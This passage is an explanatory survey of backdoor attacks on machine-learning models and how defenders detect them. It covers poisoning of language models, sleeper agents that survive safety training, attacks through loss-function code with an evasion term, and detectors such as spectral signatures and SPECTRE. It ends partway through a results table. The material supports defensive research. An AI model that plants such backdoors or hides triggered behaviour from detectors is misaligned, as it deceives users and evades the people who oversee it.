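# Whether deliberately planted backdoors look atypical enough to find and remove

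## What is a planted backdoor, and what could make it look atypical?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves as users expect, so ordinary testing gives them no reason to suspect it. Researchers have studied backdoors in modern neural networks since 2017, first in image classifiers and later in the language models behind chatbots. Many proposed defences assume that a planted backdoor should look out of place, in the training data or inside the trained model, and that a defender who knows where to look should be able to find and remove it. How far this holds depends a good deal on how the attacker gained access and what the defender can examine.

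### Two backdoors and the vocabulary

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the standard attack on an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker pastes a small red square into a small fraction of the training pictures and changes their labels to "dog". A model trained on the altered data still recognises a horse in an ordinary photograph, but it labels the same photograph "dog" if the red square is added.

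A language model produces text instead of choosing a class, so the planted behaviour can be almost anything that text can express. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after a certain string. In their main experiments, the string made the model produce gibberish instead, and each malicious document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the string, then several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). They succeeded with 250 such documents in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

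The red square and the string are triggers. What the model does once triggered, whether it answers "dog" or writes in German, is the payload. A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to plant a backdoor. The usual measure of the attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it for a classifier f as

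ASR = Pr[ f(T(x; τ)) = y ],

where x is a random test picture, T is the operation that applies the trigger τ to it, and y is the class the attacker wants. A high rate is only half of what the attacker needs. Accuracy on clean inputs must stay where it was, or the victim will throw the model away. Souly and colleagues also checked strings that merely resembled the trigger, since a backdoor that fires on near misses is one that somebody may stumble upon.

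The "dog" attack uses dirty-label poisoning, which gives examples a false label. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the false label helps because the content of the picture no longer predicts its label while the trigger does, so training pushes the model to rely on the trigger. But anyone who looks at a horse labelled "dog" will see that something is wrong. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. In one version, the attacker takes real pictures of the target class, distorts them slightly so that their natural features are harder to learn, and then adds the trigger. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). The distinction applies only partly to text. When an example pairs a prompt with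 an answer, the answer is something like a label, but a web page has no label that could be false.

### BadNets

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which first planted backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. It tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the triggered digits. *BadNets* then tested American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified about 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck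 on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the last convolutional layer of Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign model (the last of the layers that extract visual features), three groups of neurons became active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. That is about as clear a sign of atypicality as a defender could hope for, but the neurons were also useful to the attacker. When Gu and colleagues retrained the upper layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, the same neurons still fired, and accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on triggered ones. Multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 20 before the retraining lowered accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%, but also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

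### Who attacks, and what the defender holds

Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples and nothing else. This is the weakest attacker usually considered and probably the easiest to imagine in practice. Developers collect text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and NIST describes how an attacker might buy lapsed domains that a published dataset still links to. Poisoned examples could also come from outside contractors who write training data, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how feasible that is.

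An attacker who controls the training run can do more. Gu and colleagues had in mind a company that rents out training, which could poison the data and also change settings such as the learning rate. A subtler case is malicious code in a software library. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that computes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Their code creates poisoned inputs on the fly and replaces the ordinary loss with a weighted sum,

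loss = α₀ · (loss on the main task) + α₁ · (loss on the backdoor task) + α₂ · (evasion loss),

in which the optional last term penalises whatever a known defence would pick up. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model. A defender who inspects the stored training set will find nothing, because nothing in it has changed.

The third attacker edits the weights, the numbers set during training. Gu and colleagues also considered this kind of attack, and their multiplication by 20 is a simple example. Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that flip individual bits in a computer's memory, including one that flips only a single bit. Attacks on the weights may involve no poisoned examples.

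Defenders differ just as much in what they know and can access. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) distinguish a defender who holds the training data and trains the model from one who receives a finished model with its weights. They assume that both know what kind of payload to expect, which helps considerably. Other defenders see only the model's outputs. In *Probe before You Talk* (2025), the attacker offers the backdoored model through an online interface and keeps the weights private. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies the same restriction to people who download a model from a public repository, on the grounds that they typically lack the original weights for comparison and can only send prompts and read the replies.

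For language models it also matters when the poison arrives, because training has several stages:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web.
- Supervised fine-tuning continues this kind of prediction on a small set of prompts with good answers.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with no separate scoring model.
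- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rewards them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

Developers use the later stages of training partly to try to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Work on sleeper agents (language models trained to behave badly only when a trigger is present) has found that this safety training does not always remove what an attacker planted earlier.

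### Where a backdoor could look unusual

A backdoor's trigger can make the raw input look atypical. One trigger that Iwahana and colleagues used, the string "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal", stands out in ordinary text. But they also used Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure as triggers, and with these no single word is out of place. For images, Goldblum and colleagues judge that searching for outliers in the raw input works only in simple, low-dimensional cases, because comparing pixels directly is a poor way to tell whether two images are meaningfully similar.

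Latent-space detectors look for poisoned examples using the latent representation, the vector of internal activations by which a trained model encodes an input. They assume that poisoned and clean examples form distinguishable groups in this space, an assumption called latent separability.

A poisoned example could also be atypical in its effect on training. An early method described by NIST excludes examples that lower the model's accuracy, but this is little use against a backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Khaddaj and colleagues look at how quickly the model's response to the trigger grows as the number of poisoned examples increases. Measuring this directly takes a lot of computation. They trained 100,000 models for one poisoned set of small images.

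Finally, a backdoored model may behave atypically when triggered. Goldblum and colleagues describe a test called STRIP, which blends a suspect picture with harmless ones. If the prediction hardly changes, a small part of the picture is probably determining it. A defender with the weights can also look for atypical activity inside the model, and the dedicated neurons in BadNets suggest that there will be some to find. The evidence from language models is less encouraging. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers, planted in pretraining, that switch a model's output language. They compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that ordinarily encode the output language. The overlap was equivalent to between three and six shared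 heads, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the trigger uses components the model already had. The payload here was an ordinary skill, so a stranger payload might leave a more distinct trace, but a defender cannot count on finding a separate component for the backdoor.

### Four different tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean several tasks that need different access and give different results. Flagging poisoned examples requires the training data and produces a list of suspect examples. Determining whether a model is backdoored may not reveal the trigger. In one method that Goldblum and colleagues describe, defenders train many clean and backdoored models, then train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs.

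Reconstructing the trigger means recovering a working one from the trained model. Neural Cleanse, the first method of this kind, computes for each class the smallest change that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspect, and the change is a guess at the trigger.

Removing the behaviour means altering the model so that the trigger no longer works. This may not require any of the other three. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a second backdoor with their own trigger and then trained it away, the unknown backdoor weakened too. Conversely, a defender who has flagged every poisoned example still has a backdoored model if training has already finished. *Probe before You Talk* instead screens incoming prompts for triggers, which blocks the attack without changing the model.

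### Why a good detector mostly flags clean data

Suppose that a training set holds one million examples and that 1,000 of them are poisoned. A detector catches 99% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Abbasi and colleagues ask for exactly these two rates when researchers report on a detector, and here both look excellent. The detector flags 990 poisoned examples. It also flags 1% of 999,000 clean ones, which is 9,990. The poisoned share of everything it flags is

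990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%.

The other 91% is clean, simply because there was so much more clean data to be wrong about.

Deleting all the flagged examples would also remove 1% of the clean data. Losing a random 1% would have little effect, but a detector of atypical examples is likely to wrongly flag rare dog breeds, odd camera angles or little-used dialects. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that matter for generalisation (performance on new inputs) appear in only a few training examples. Deletion could therefore make the model much worse on an uncommon subject while barely changing its average accuracy.

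In return, the defender is left with ten poisoned examples instead of 1,000. Ten would probably be harmless in the gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues, where 100 documents were too few. A detector that caught only 75% would leave 250, which was enough for that attack to work. The 9% is a much better result if people can read the flagged examples before the defender deletes anything. They would have 10,980 items to check instead of a million, and poison would be about ninety times as common among those items as in the full set. Readers will catch a false label more easily than a clean-label poison.

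False positives are a much bigger problem in pretraining, where poisoned documents can be far rarer. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained saw 260 billion tokens. If its clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, its training data contained roughly 155 million clean documents and 250 poisoned ones. The same detector would catch 248 of the poisoned documents but also flag about 1.5 million clean ones, so only about one in 6,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. For at least half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one clean document in 600,000.

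## How do detectors score training examples as atypical?

Defenders who want to find poisoned images usually begin with what looks like a mistake: they train a classifier on the suspect data and let it learn the backdoor. They do this because a model that has learned to use the trigger will encode it prominently, and the poison is then easier to find in the latent representation than in the pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, set out a procedure that many later detectors follow:

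1. Train a classifier on all the data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the latent representation, usually from one of the last layers.
3. Group the examples by label and score each one by how far it departs from the others in its group.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the rest.

Detectors score each label's examples separately because the poisoned examples carry the label the attacker wants. A poisoned "dog" class contains both real dogs and horses with a red square, and the defender hopes to tell them apart.

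Detectors work badly when they score raw inputs instead of the network's activations. Tran and colleagues scored raw pixels and found the signal too weak to detect. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) sorted handwritten digits into poisoned and clean groups with 99.97% accuracy using the network's activations, but only 58.6% using the pixels.

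### Why poison should separate

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, offer two explanations, which they call heuristic, for why poisoned examples separate from clean ones. One is that the trigger has to overpower the real content of the picture. If a red square is added to a picture of a horse to make the model answer "dog", most of what the model has learned about horses still counts against that answer, so the trigger must add a very strong signal of its own. That signal is present in every poisoned example and absent from the clean ones, so it moves the whole poisoned group away from the rest of the class.

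The other explanation is that the model learns a separate shortcut. It can apply the rule "red square means dog" without knowing anything about dogs. Training has in effect given the model two unrelated tasks, and nothing pushes it to encode their examples in the same place.

Traffic-sign experiments in *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) fit both accounts. The researchers pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, and their backdoored models gave at least 98.7% of them the attacker's label. The models evidently relied on the trigger and largely ignored the image beneath it. A clean-label attack can partly test which account is right, because the picture's content already matches its label and the trigger should have less to overpower. Qi and colleagues still measured a clear separation for one such attack. Its silhouette score was 0.40, against 0.47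 for an ordinary patch with false labels, where scores closer to 1 mean the two groups are more distinct. This favours the shortcut explanation, but only weakly, because the attack also distorts its pictures to make their real content harder to recognise.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues score examples by how far they lie along a single direction. Let R(xᵢ) be the representation of example i, let R̄ be the average over its class, and let v be the top singular vector of the centred representations, which is the direction in which the class varies most. The score is

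τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )².

The defender sets an upper limit on how many examples the attacker could have poisoned and deletes 1.5 times that number from each class.

The direction of greatest variance can reveal poison because a distant group adds variance along the line that joins the two averages. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean averages, the covariance matrix of the whole class is

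Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term grows with the square of the distance, so a large enough gap will pull v towards Δ. Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

then some cut-off along v leaves less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it.

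The required gap is large when poison is rare. The averages must be about 7.7σ apart at 10% poison and about 17.3σ apart at 2%. The researchers did not try to find the best constant, and detection often works with smaller gaps. But σ² must be at least as large as the variance of the clean examples in the direction where they vary most, even if that direction has nothing to do with the trigger.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one class, with a coloured pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In most runs, only a handful of poisoned pictures remained after the deletion. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate after retraining was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned pictures. They also merged cats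 and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the natural variation, and the method still removed every poisoned car from it. Others have since applied the method to models of source code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that existing attacks on these models reach a 100% success rate when 1% of the training data is poisoned.

### How natural variation hides a shift

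Suppose that a class has 5,000 pictures, of which 100 (2%) are poisoned, and that the trigger shifts each of these by a distance d. Along the direction of the shift the clean pictures have a variance of 1. The poison raises the variance there by

0.02 × 0.98 × d²,

which is 1.96 for d = 10 and 0.18 for d = 3. The total is therefore 2.96 or 1.18.

Now suppose the clean pictures also vary in some harmless way, such as the brightness of the background, with a variance of 5 along that direction. The top singular vector will follow the background in both cases. The defender deletes the 150 pictures with the most extreme backgrounds, and about three of them are poisoned, as in a random sample. The defender misses the poison even at d = 10, although it sits ten standard deviations from the clean average along the trigger's direction and would be obvious there. The shift would have to exceed 14 before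 the trigger's direction had the larger variance.

Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the representations so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. At d = 10, the variance along the background direction falls from 5 to 1 while the variance along the trigger's direction stays at 2.96, so the top singular vector now points along the trigger's direction. The 150 deleted pictures would then include practically all 100 poisoned ones. Whitening helps less at d = 3, where the variance is 1.18 along the trigger's direction and 1 along the others, a difference that chance variation could obscure. Even if the method found the right direction, the clean and poisoned pictures would overlap, and if both groups follow a normal distribution, only about 70 of the poisoned pictures would be among the 150 deleted.

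Whitening needs the covariance of the clean data, but the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Using the covariance of the whole class would defeat the purpose, because it would divide the variance along the trigger's direction by 2.96 and leave every direction with a variance of exactly 1.

### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem with robust statistics. It estimates the mean and covariance with a method that a small share of arbitrary points cannot move far, then uses them to whiten the whole class. The theoretical guarantee assumes that clean data follow a normal distribution, and the number of examples it requires grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions for about 5,000 pictures, so *SPECTRE* first reduces them to the k directions with the most variance. Because too small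 a k can lose the trigger's direction and too large a k can make the estimate inaccurate, it tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score after whitening. Comparing this average across classes also identifies the class that the attacker targeted.

The final score adapts to how widely the poison has spread:

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

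Here h̃ᵢ is the whitened representation and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, including the poisoned ones. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared length of h̃ᵢ, up to a constant. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, because each extreme fails on some attacks. Projecting on one direction misses part of a strong signature, which can occupy several. When 500 pictures carried a single-pixel trigger, scoring by that projection left 118 of them in the data, while α = 4 left none. The squared length has a different problem, which is that it mixes a weak signature in a few directions with noise from all the others. When 62 poisoned pictures were split among three different trigger pixels, scoring by squared length left 22 of them, while α = 4 left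 five.

In one test, an attack using 125 poisoned pictures with a single-pixel trigger succeeded 63% of the time. Filtering by spectral signatures and retraining raised the success rate to 83%, because the filter deleted clean pictures and kept the poisoned ones. Using SPECTRE instead reduced the success rate to zero. Hayase and colleagues also removed parts of SPECTRE, their method, to see which mattered. Against the same attack, it found none of the 125 poisoned pictures without whitening, 51 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used the robust covariance estimate.

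### Looking for two groups

Activation clustering splits each class in two instead of ranking its members. Chen and colleagues take the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, and apply k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. With k = 2 it will always return two clusters, even for a perfectly clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

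- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, and a poisoned one into a large and a small cluster.
- **Silhouette score.** Two clusters should fit a poisoned class better than a clean one. Their suggested threshold lies between 0.10 and 0.15.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and asks it to label the missing examples. If it calls the supposed speed-limit signs stop signs, they are probably poison.

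The last test was the most reliable but requires another round of training. The method also perfectly separated poisoned from clean film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review labelled negative. All these tests used a lot of poison, at least about a tenth of the target class. Subtler triggers are harder to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean representations do not separate well.

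SCAn, the detector in *Demon in the Variant*, uses the other classes to work out what normal variation looks like. Tang and colleagues treat each representation as the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. They assume that the variation follows the same distribution in every class: people smile in much the same way whoever they are. From a small set of clean examples they estimate this distribution, then ask of each class whether one identity or two would better explain it. The statistic is a likelihood ratio,

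J = 2 log( P(class | two identities) / P(class | one identity) ),

and they flag classes whose J, after rescaling, lies far above the median for all classes. Comparing with the median means that SCAn can fail if the attacker targets many classes at once. With 1% of the data as a clean reference, it began to miss some when the researchers planted eight or more triggers.

Tang and colleagues built SCAn to detect TaCT, an attack they also designed, in which the trigger works only on pictures from one source class. The attacker adds pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the model has to use the picture's content as well as the trigger. On traffic signs, when each detector caught 95% of the infected classes, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, while SCAn wrongly flagged only 0.15%.

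### Results on six attacks

Qi and colleagues compared all four detectors on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned pictures, or 0.3% of the training set. None of the six attacks in the table adapts to the detector being tested. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
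| Faint pattern over the whole picture (Blend) | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Invisible trigger made for each picture (ISSBA) | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Different trigger for each picture (Dynamic) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| One source class only (TaCT) | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| *Clean data deleted* | 4.2–4.4% | 0–7.1% | 0–4.9% | 0.2% |

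SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison every time, while also removing about 100 clean pictures out of 50,000. The other three detectors were erratic. Some of their averages were close to one third or two thirds, which suggests that a detector found all the poison in one or two of the three runs and none in the rest, so a defender with one dataset could not rely on the average. The amount of poison may partly explain this, since Tang and colleagues had tested SCAn on data in which 2% of the pictures were mislabelled.

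Removing most of the poisoned pictures did not always disable the backdoor. Against the Dynamic attack, spectral signatures left about 18 of the 150 poisoned pictures in the training set, and the trigger still worked 72.4% of the time after retraining. With SPECTRE, the attack success rate after retraining was between 0.8% and 7.7% across the six attacks.

The spectral signatures algorithm deletes more clean data because it removes examples from all ten classes, including the nine that the attacker never touched. Both this algorithm and SPECTRE take the expected amount of poison as an input and use it to set how much they delete. When Qi and colleagues ran them on a training set with no poison, spectral signatures deleted 15% of the set and SPECTRE deleted 1.5%.

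The favourable results depend on the poisoned examples separating from the clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack whose poisoned pictures do not show the trigger. Spectral signatures found none of these pictures for most pairs of classes, even when the researchers gave the detector the class to search. Qi and colleagues later designed two attacks specifically to reduce separation, and these defeated all four detectors, including SPECTRE.

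### Loss and speed of learning

If a backdoor is a shortcut, the model should also learn it quickly. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) credits Li and colleagues (2021) with observing that poisoned examples converge faster than clean ones early in training. A defender can therefore track the loss on each example and flag those with the lowest early loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning, as Abbasi and colleagues describe it, isolates these examples and then trains the model to unlearn them. The defender doesn't need to isolate every poisoned example, because the aim is to break the link between the trigger and the label.

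Low loss is an ambiguous sign of poisoning. A plain photograph of a common object is also easy to learn, and a trigger that is hard to recognise may take as long to learn as any natural feature. Confusion Training tries to widen the difference in loss between poisoned and clean examples by mixing in clean examples with wrong labels that keep changing. This makes it hard for the model to fit ordinary content but leaves it able to fit the trigger, so the defender suspects examples whose labels the model can still predict.

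Other detectors alter the model or its input and check how the prediction changes. PSBD randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how the prediction shifts. Another detector amplifies the pixel values, because this tends to change the predicted label less often for poisoned images than for clean ones.

### The strongest recent detectors

The best figures so far come from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*. Their method addresses the same problem as whitening, but it accounts for natural variation one picture at a time. The defender holds 30 trusted pictures of each class. For each suspect picture with representation h, the method finds the weighted average of the trusted representations hⱼ that comes closest to it, by minimising

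‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², with αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1,

and keeps the difference between h and that average. A mixture of clean dogs may account for an unusual pose or background but should not account for a red square.

A large difference alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because a clean picture of a rare breed may also look unlike all 30 trusted pictures. So Yang and colleagues look for a shift that many pictures in a class share. They pick the classes where this shift is unusually strong and score each picture in them by how far it lies along the shift. They set the threshold using the trusted pictures, so the defender doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

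Yang and colleagues tested their method on three datasets against twelve attacks, including an adaptive one from Qi and colleagues. On each dataset, it caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. Deleting the flagged images and retraining brought the average attack success rate below 1%. The method found more of the poisoned images on average than eight other methods, including a version of SPECTRE that the researchers had given the target class and the number of poisoned images.

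These conditions were somewhat easier than those of Qi and colleagues. The poison typically made up 1% or 5% of the data, instead of 0.3%, and the main comparison left out attack configurations with a success rate of 80% or less. The method also assumes a single target class. Unequal class sizes could be another problem. *RPP* (2026) argues that existing defences implicitly assume balanced training sets, but real training sets are rarely balanced.

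The need for trusted pictures may be the more serious limitation. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the clean-label poisoned pictures. In the same study, a single poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than chance. But Tang and colleagues found that SCAn still worked when up to 17% of its clean set was contaminated.

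Han and colleagues train a feature extractor on a separate dataset, then score each suspect picture by its similarity to a small set of examples already confirmed as poisoned or clean. On CIFAR-10 this found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures while discarding less than 2% of the data, though the attacks used no trigger and aimed to get one chosen picture misclassified. Against four clean-label backdoor attacks, they report that their method was the only defence to suppress the attacks without discarding too much data. The one other defence with a much lower attack success rate deleted so many pictures that the retrained model's accuracy fell below 50%. The method requires someone to have already found a few of the poisoned examples, for instance while investigating an earlier attack.

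## Is a planted trigger different in kind from an ordinary feature?

Detectors such as SPECTRE use methods from robust statistics, which assume that most of the data follow a distribution of known structure and that an adversary supplies the rest. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a defender has no general way to tell a trigger from a feature that was already in the data, since both are patterns that help predict a label.

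In one case, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The altered pictures are fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so a detector that flagged them would need some basis for not flagging genuine photographs of cats in hats.

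An ordinary feature can act like a backdoor trigger even when nobody has tampered with the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to some other picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, deer antlers push models towards "deer" in the same way. Researchers call such features natural backdoors, and they seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a search of public image collections for everyday objects that often appear alongside other things. An attacker can create a working poisoned dataset by relabelling those photographs, without editing the images.

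Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a statistical version of the claim. Their detector sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, but does not know how the attacker makes poisoned examples. The two distributions may overlap only slightly, by at most β. If infinitely many different examples are possible, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number of possible examples is finite but very large, |X|, an error rate of α requires a training set of at least roughly

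N ≈ √( β · |X| · log(1/2α) ).

A CIFAR-10 picture can take about 10^7398 different values, so N would run to thousands of digits.

*ASSET* (2023), which proposes another detector, concludes that a perfect detector must exist if triggered pictures never occur naturally, because the clean and poisoned distributions then do not overlap. The two results are compatible, because the bound disappears when β is zero. But building the perfect detector requires knowing exactly which pictures can occur naturally, and a real defender has only a sample of them. The argument also does not apply to triggered pictures that do occur naturally, such as cats in hats.

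### What defences assume

It follows that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort the assumptions into four kinds:

- Poisoned and clean examples separate in the latent representation. An attacker who knows that a detector relies on this can design poison that separates less.
- The trigger has a particular structure, such as being small. A hat is not small, yet it can pass unnoticed.
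- Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. Some clean-label attacks violate this.
- The clean features that matter are common. If each appears in more examples than the attacker can alter, a defender can train many models on different parts of the data and certify that their combined answer will not change. But many useful features are rare, so the certificates cover only small amounts of poison unless the defender accepts lower accuracy.

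### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They treat a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples that have the feature, after training on a set that contains exactly k others with it. The output here is a margin: the score of the example's labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. The strength of the feature is

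s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the change when the training set gains one more example with the feature. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, while one more picture containing sky hardly matters. Poisoned pictures carry the attacker's label, so for a trigger g measures how well the backdoor works.

The assumption compares the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of examples. It is justified on the grounds that a backdoor does not work without poison and works well with it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. That rise need not occur at the value of k where the defender measures. If another equally common feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

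### Searching for a group that supports itself

To measure strength directly, the defender would have to know which examples contain the trigger. Datamodels offer a way around this. A datamodel predicts the result of training from a list of the examples that were in the training set. For a given example z, and a model trained on a subset S′,

output on z ≈ Σ w(z, i), summed over every example i in S′.

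The weight w(z, i) estimates how much training on example i contributes to the output on z. To find the weights, researchers train many models on random subsets and fit the linear formula to their outputs.

Khaddaj and colleagues show that the strength of a feature shared by a group G is then approximately

s(G) ≈ average over z in G of [ mean of w(z, i) for i in G − mean of w(z, j) for j outside G ].

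The subtraction is needed because all the subsets are the same size, so adding a member of the group means removing an outsider. A strong feature therefore corresponds to a group whose members support one another far more than the rest of the data supports them. Horses with red squares are such a group, because training on one makes the model more likely to call the others "dog", while training on ordinary horses makes it less likely to do so.

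If the trigger's lead over other features is large enough compared with the datamodels' errors, the poisoned set is provably the best-scoring group of its size. Finding that group exactly is impractical, and even a simplified version of the problem took commercial software several days. The researchers instead use a shortcut that the proof does not cover. They start with a random group and repeatedly swap one member for one outsider, choosing the swap that most improves the total, until no swap helps. Since they do not know how many poisoned examples there are, they try ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starts for each. Examples that appear often in the final groups get high scores, and the defence deletes the 10% with the highest scores.

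### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks, training 100,000 small networks per attack, each on a random half of the data. They first checked the assumption, using their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned. They ranked all the pictures by estimated trigger strength and scored the ranking. The score is 100 if every poisoned picture ranks above every clean one and about 50 if the ranking is random.

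Seven attacks scored between 97.0 and 99.9, but the eighth, which put false labels on 5% of the data, scored only 60.9. A random half of that training set contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures. These were enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding one more had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. With subsets of 30% instead of 50%, the score rose to 99.34. A real defender could not have seen the low score, because computing it requires knowing which pictures are poisoned. The defender could try several subset sizes, but each needs its own set of trained models.

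The search does not use that knowledge, and it ranked the pictures less well, with scores from 74.4 to 95.5. Deleting the pictures it ranked highest and retraining still disabled all eight backdoors. For attack 2, which had the low score, the researchers deleted 20% of the data instead of 10%. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of test pictures that the model labels correctly, before and after the deletion.

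| Attack and share poisoned | Accuracy, triggered pictures | Accuracy, clean pictures | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SPECTRE | Attack success, group search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9 → 85.1 | 86.6 → 85.1 | 87.9% | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9 → 83.1 | 86.7 → 83.4 | 96.4% | not given | 1.4% |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.6 → 84.1 | 86.4 → 84.8 | 50.5% | 55.7% | 1.2% |
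| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7 → 83.7 | 86.2 → 84.6 | 99.2% | not given | 2.3% |
| 5. Clean-label, distorted, 1.5% | 75.6 → 83.7 | 86.9 → 83.8 | 15.7% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
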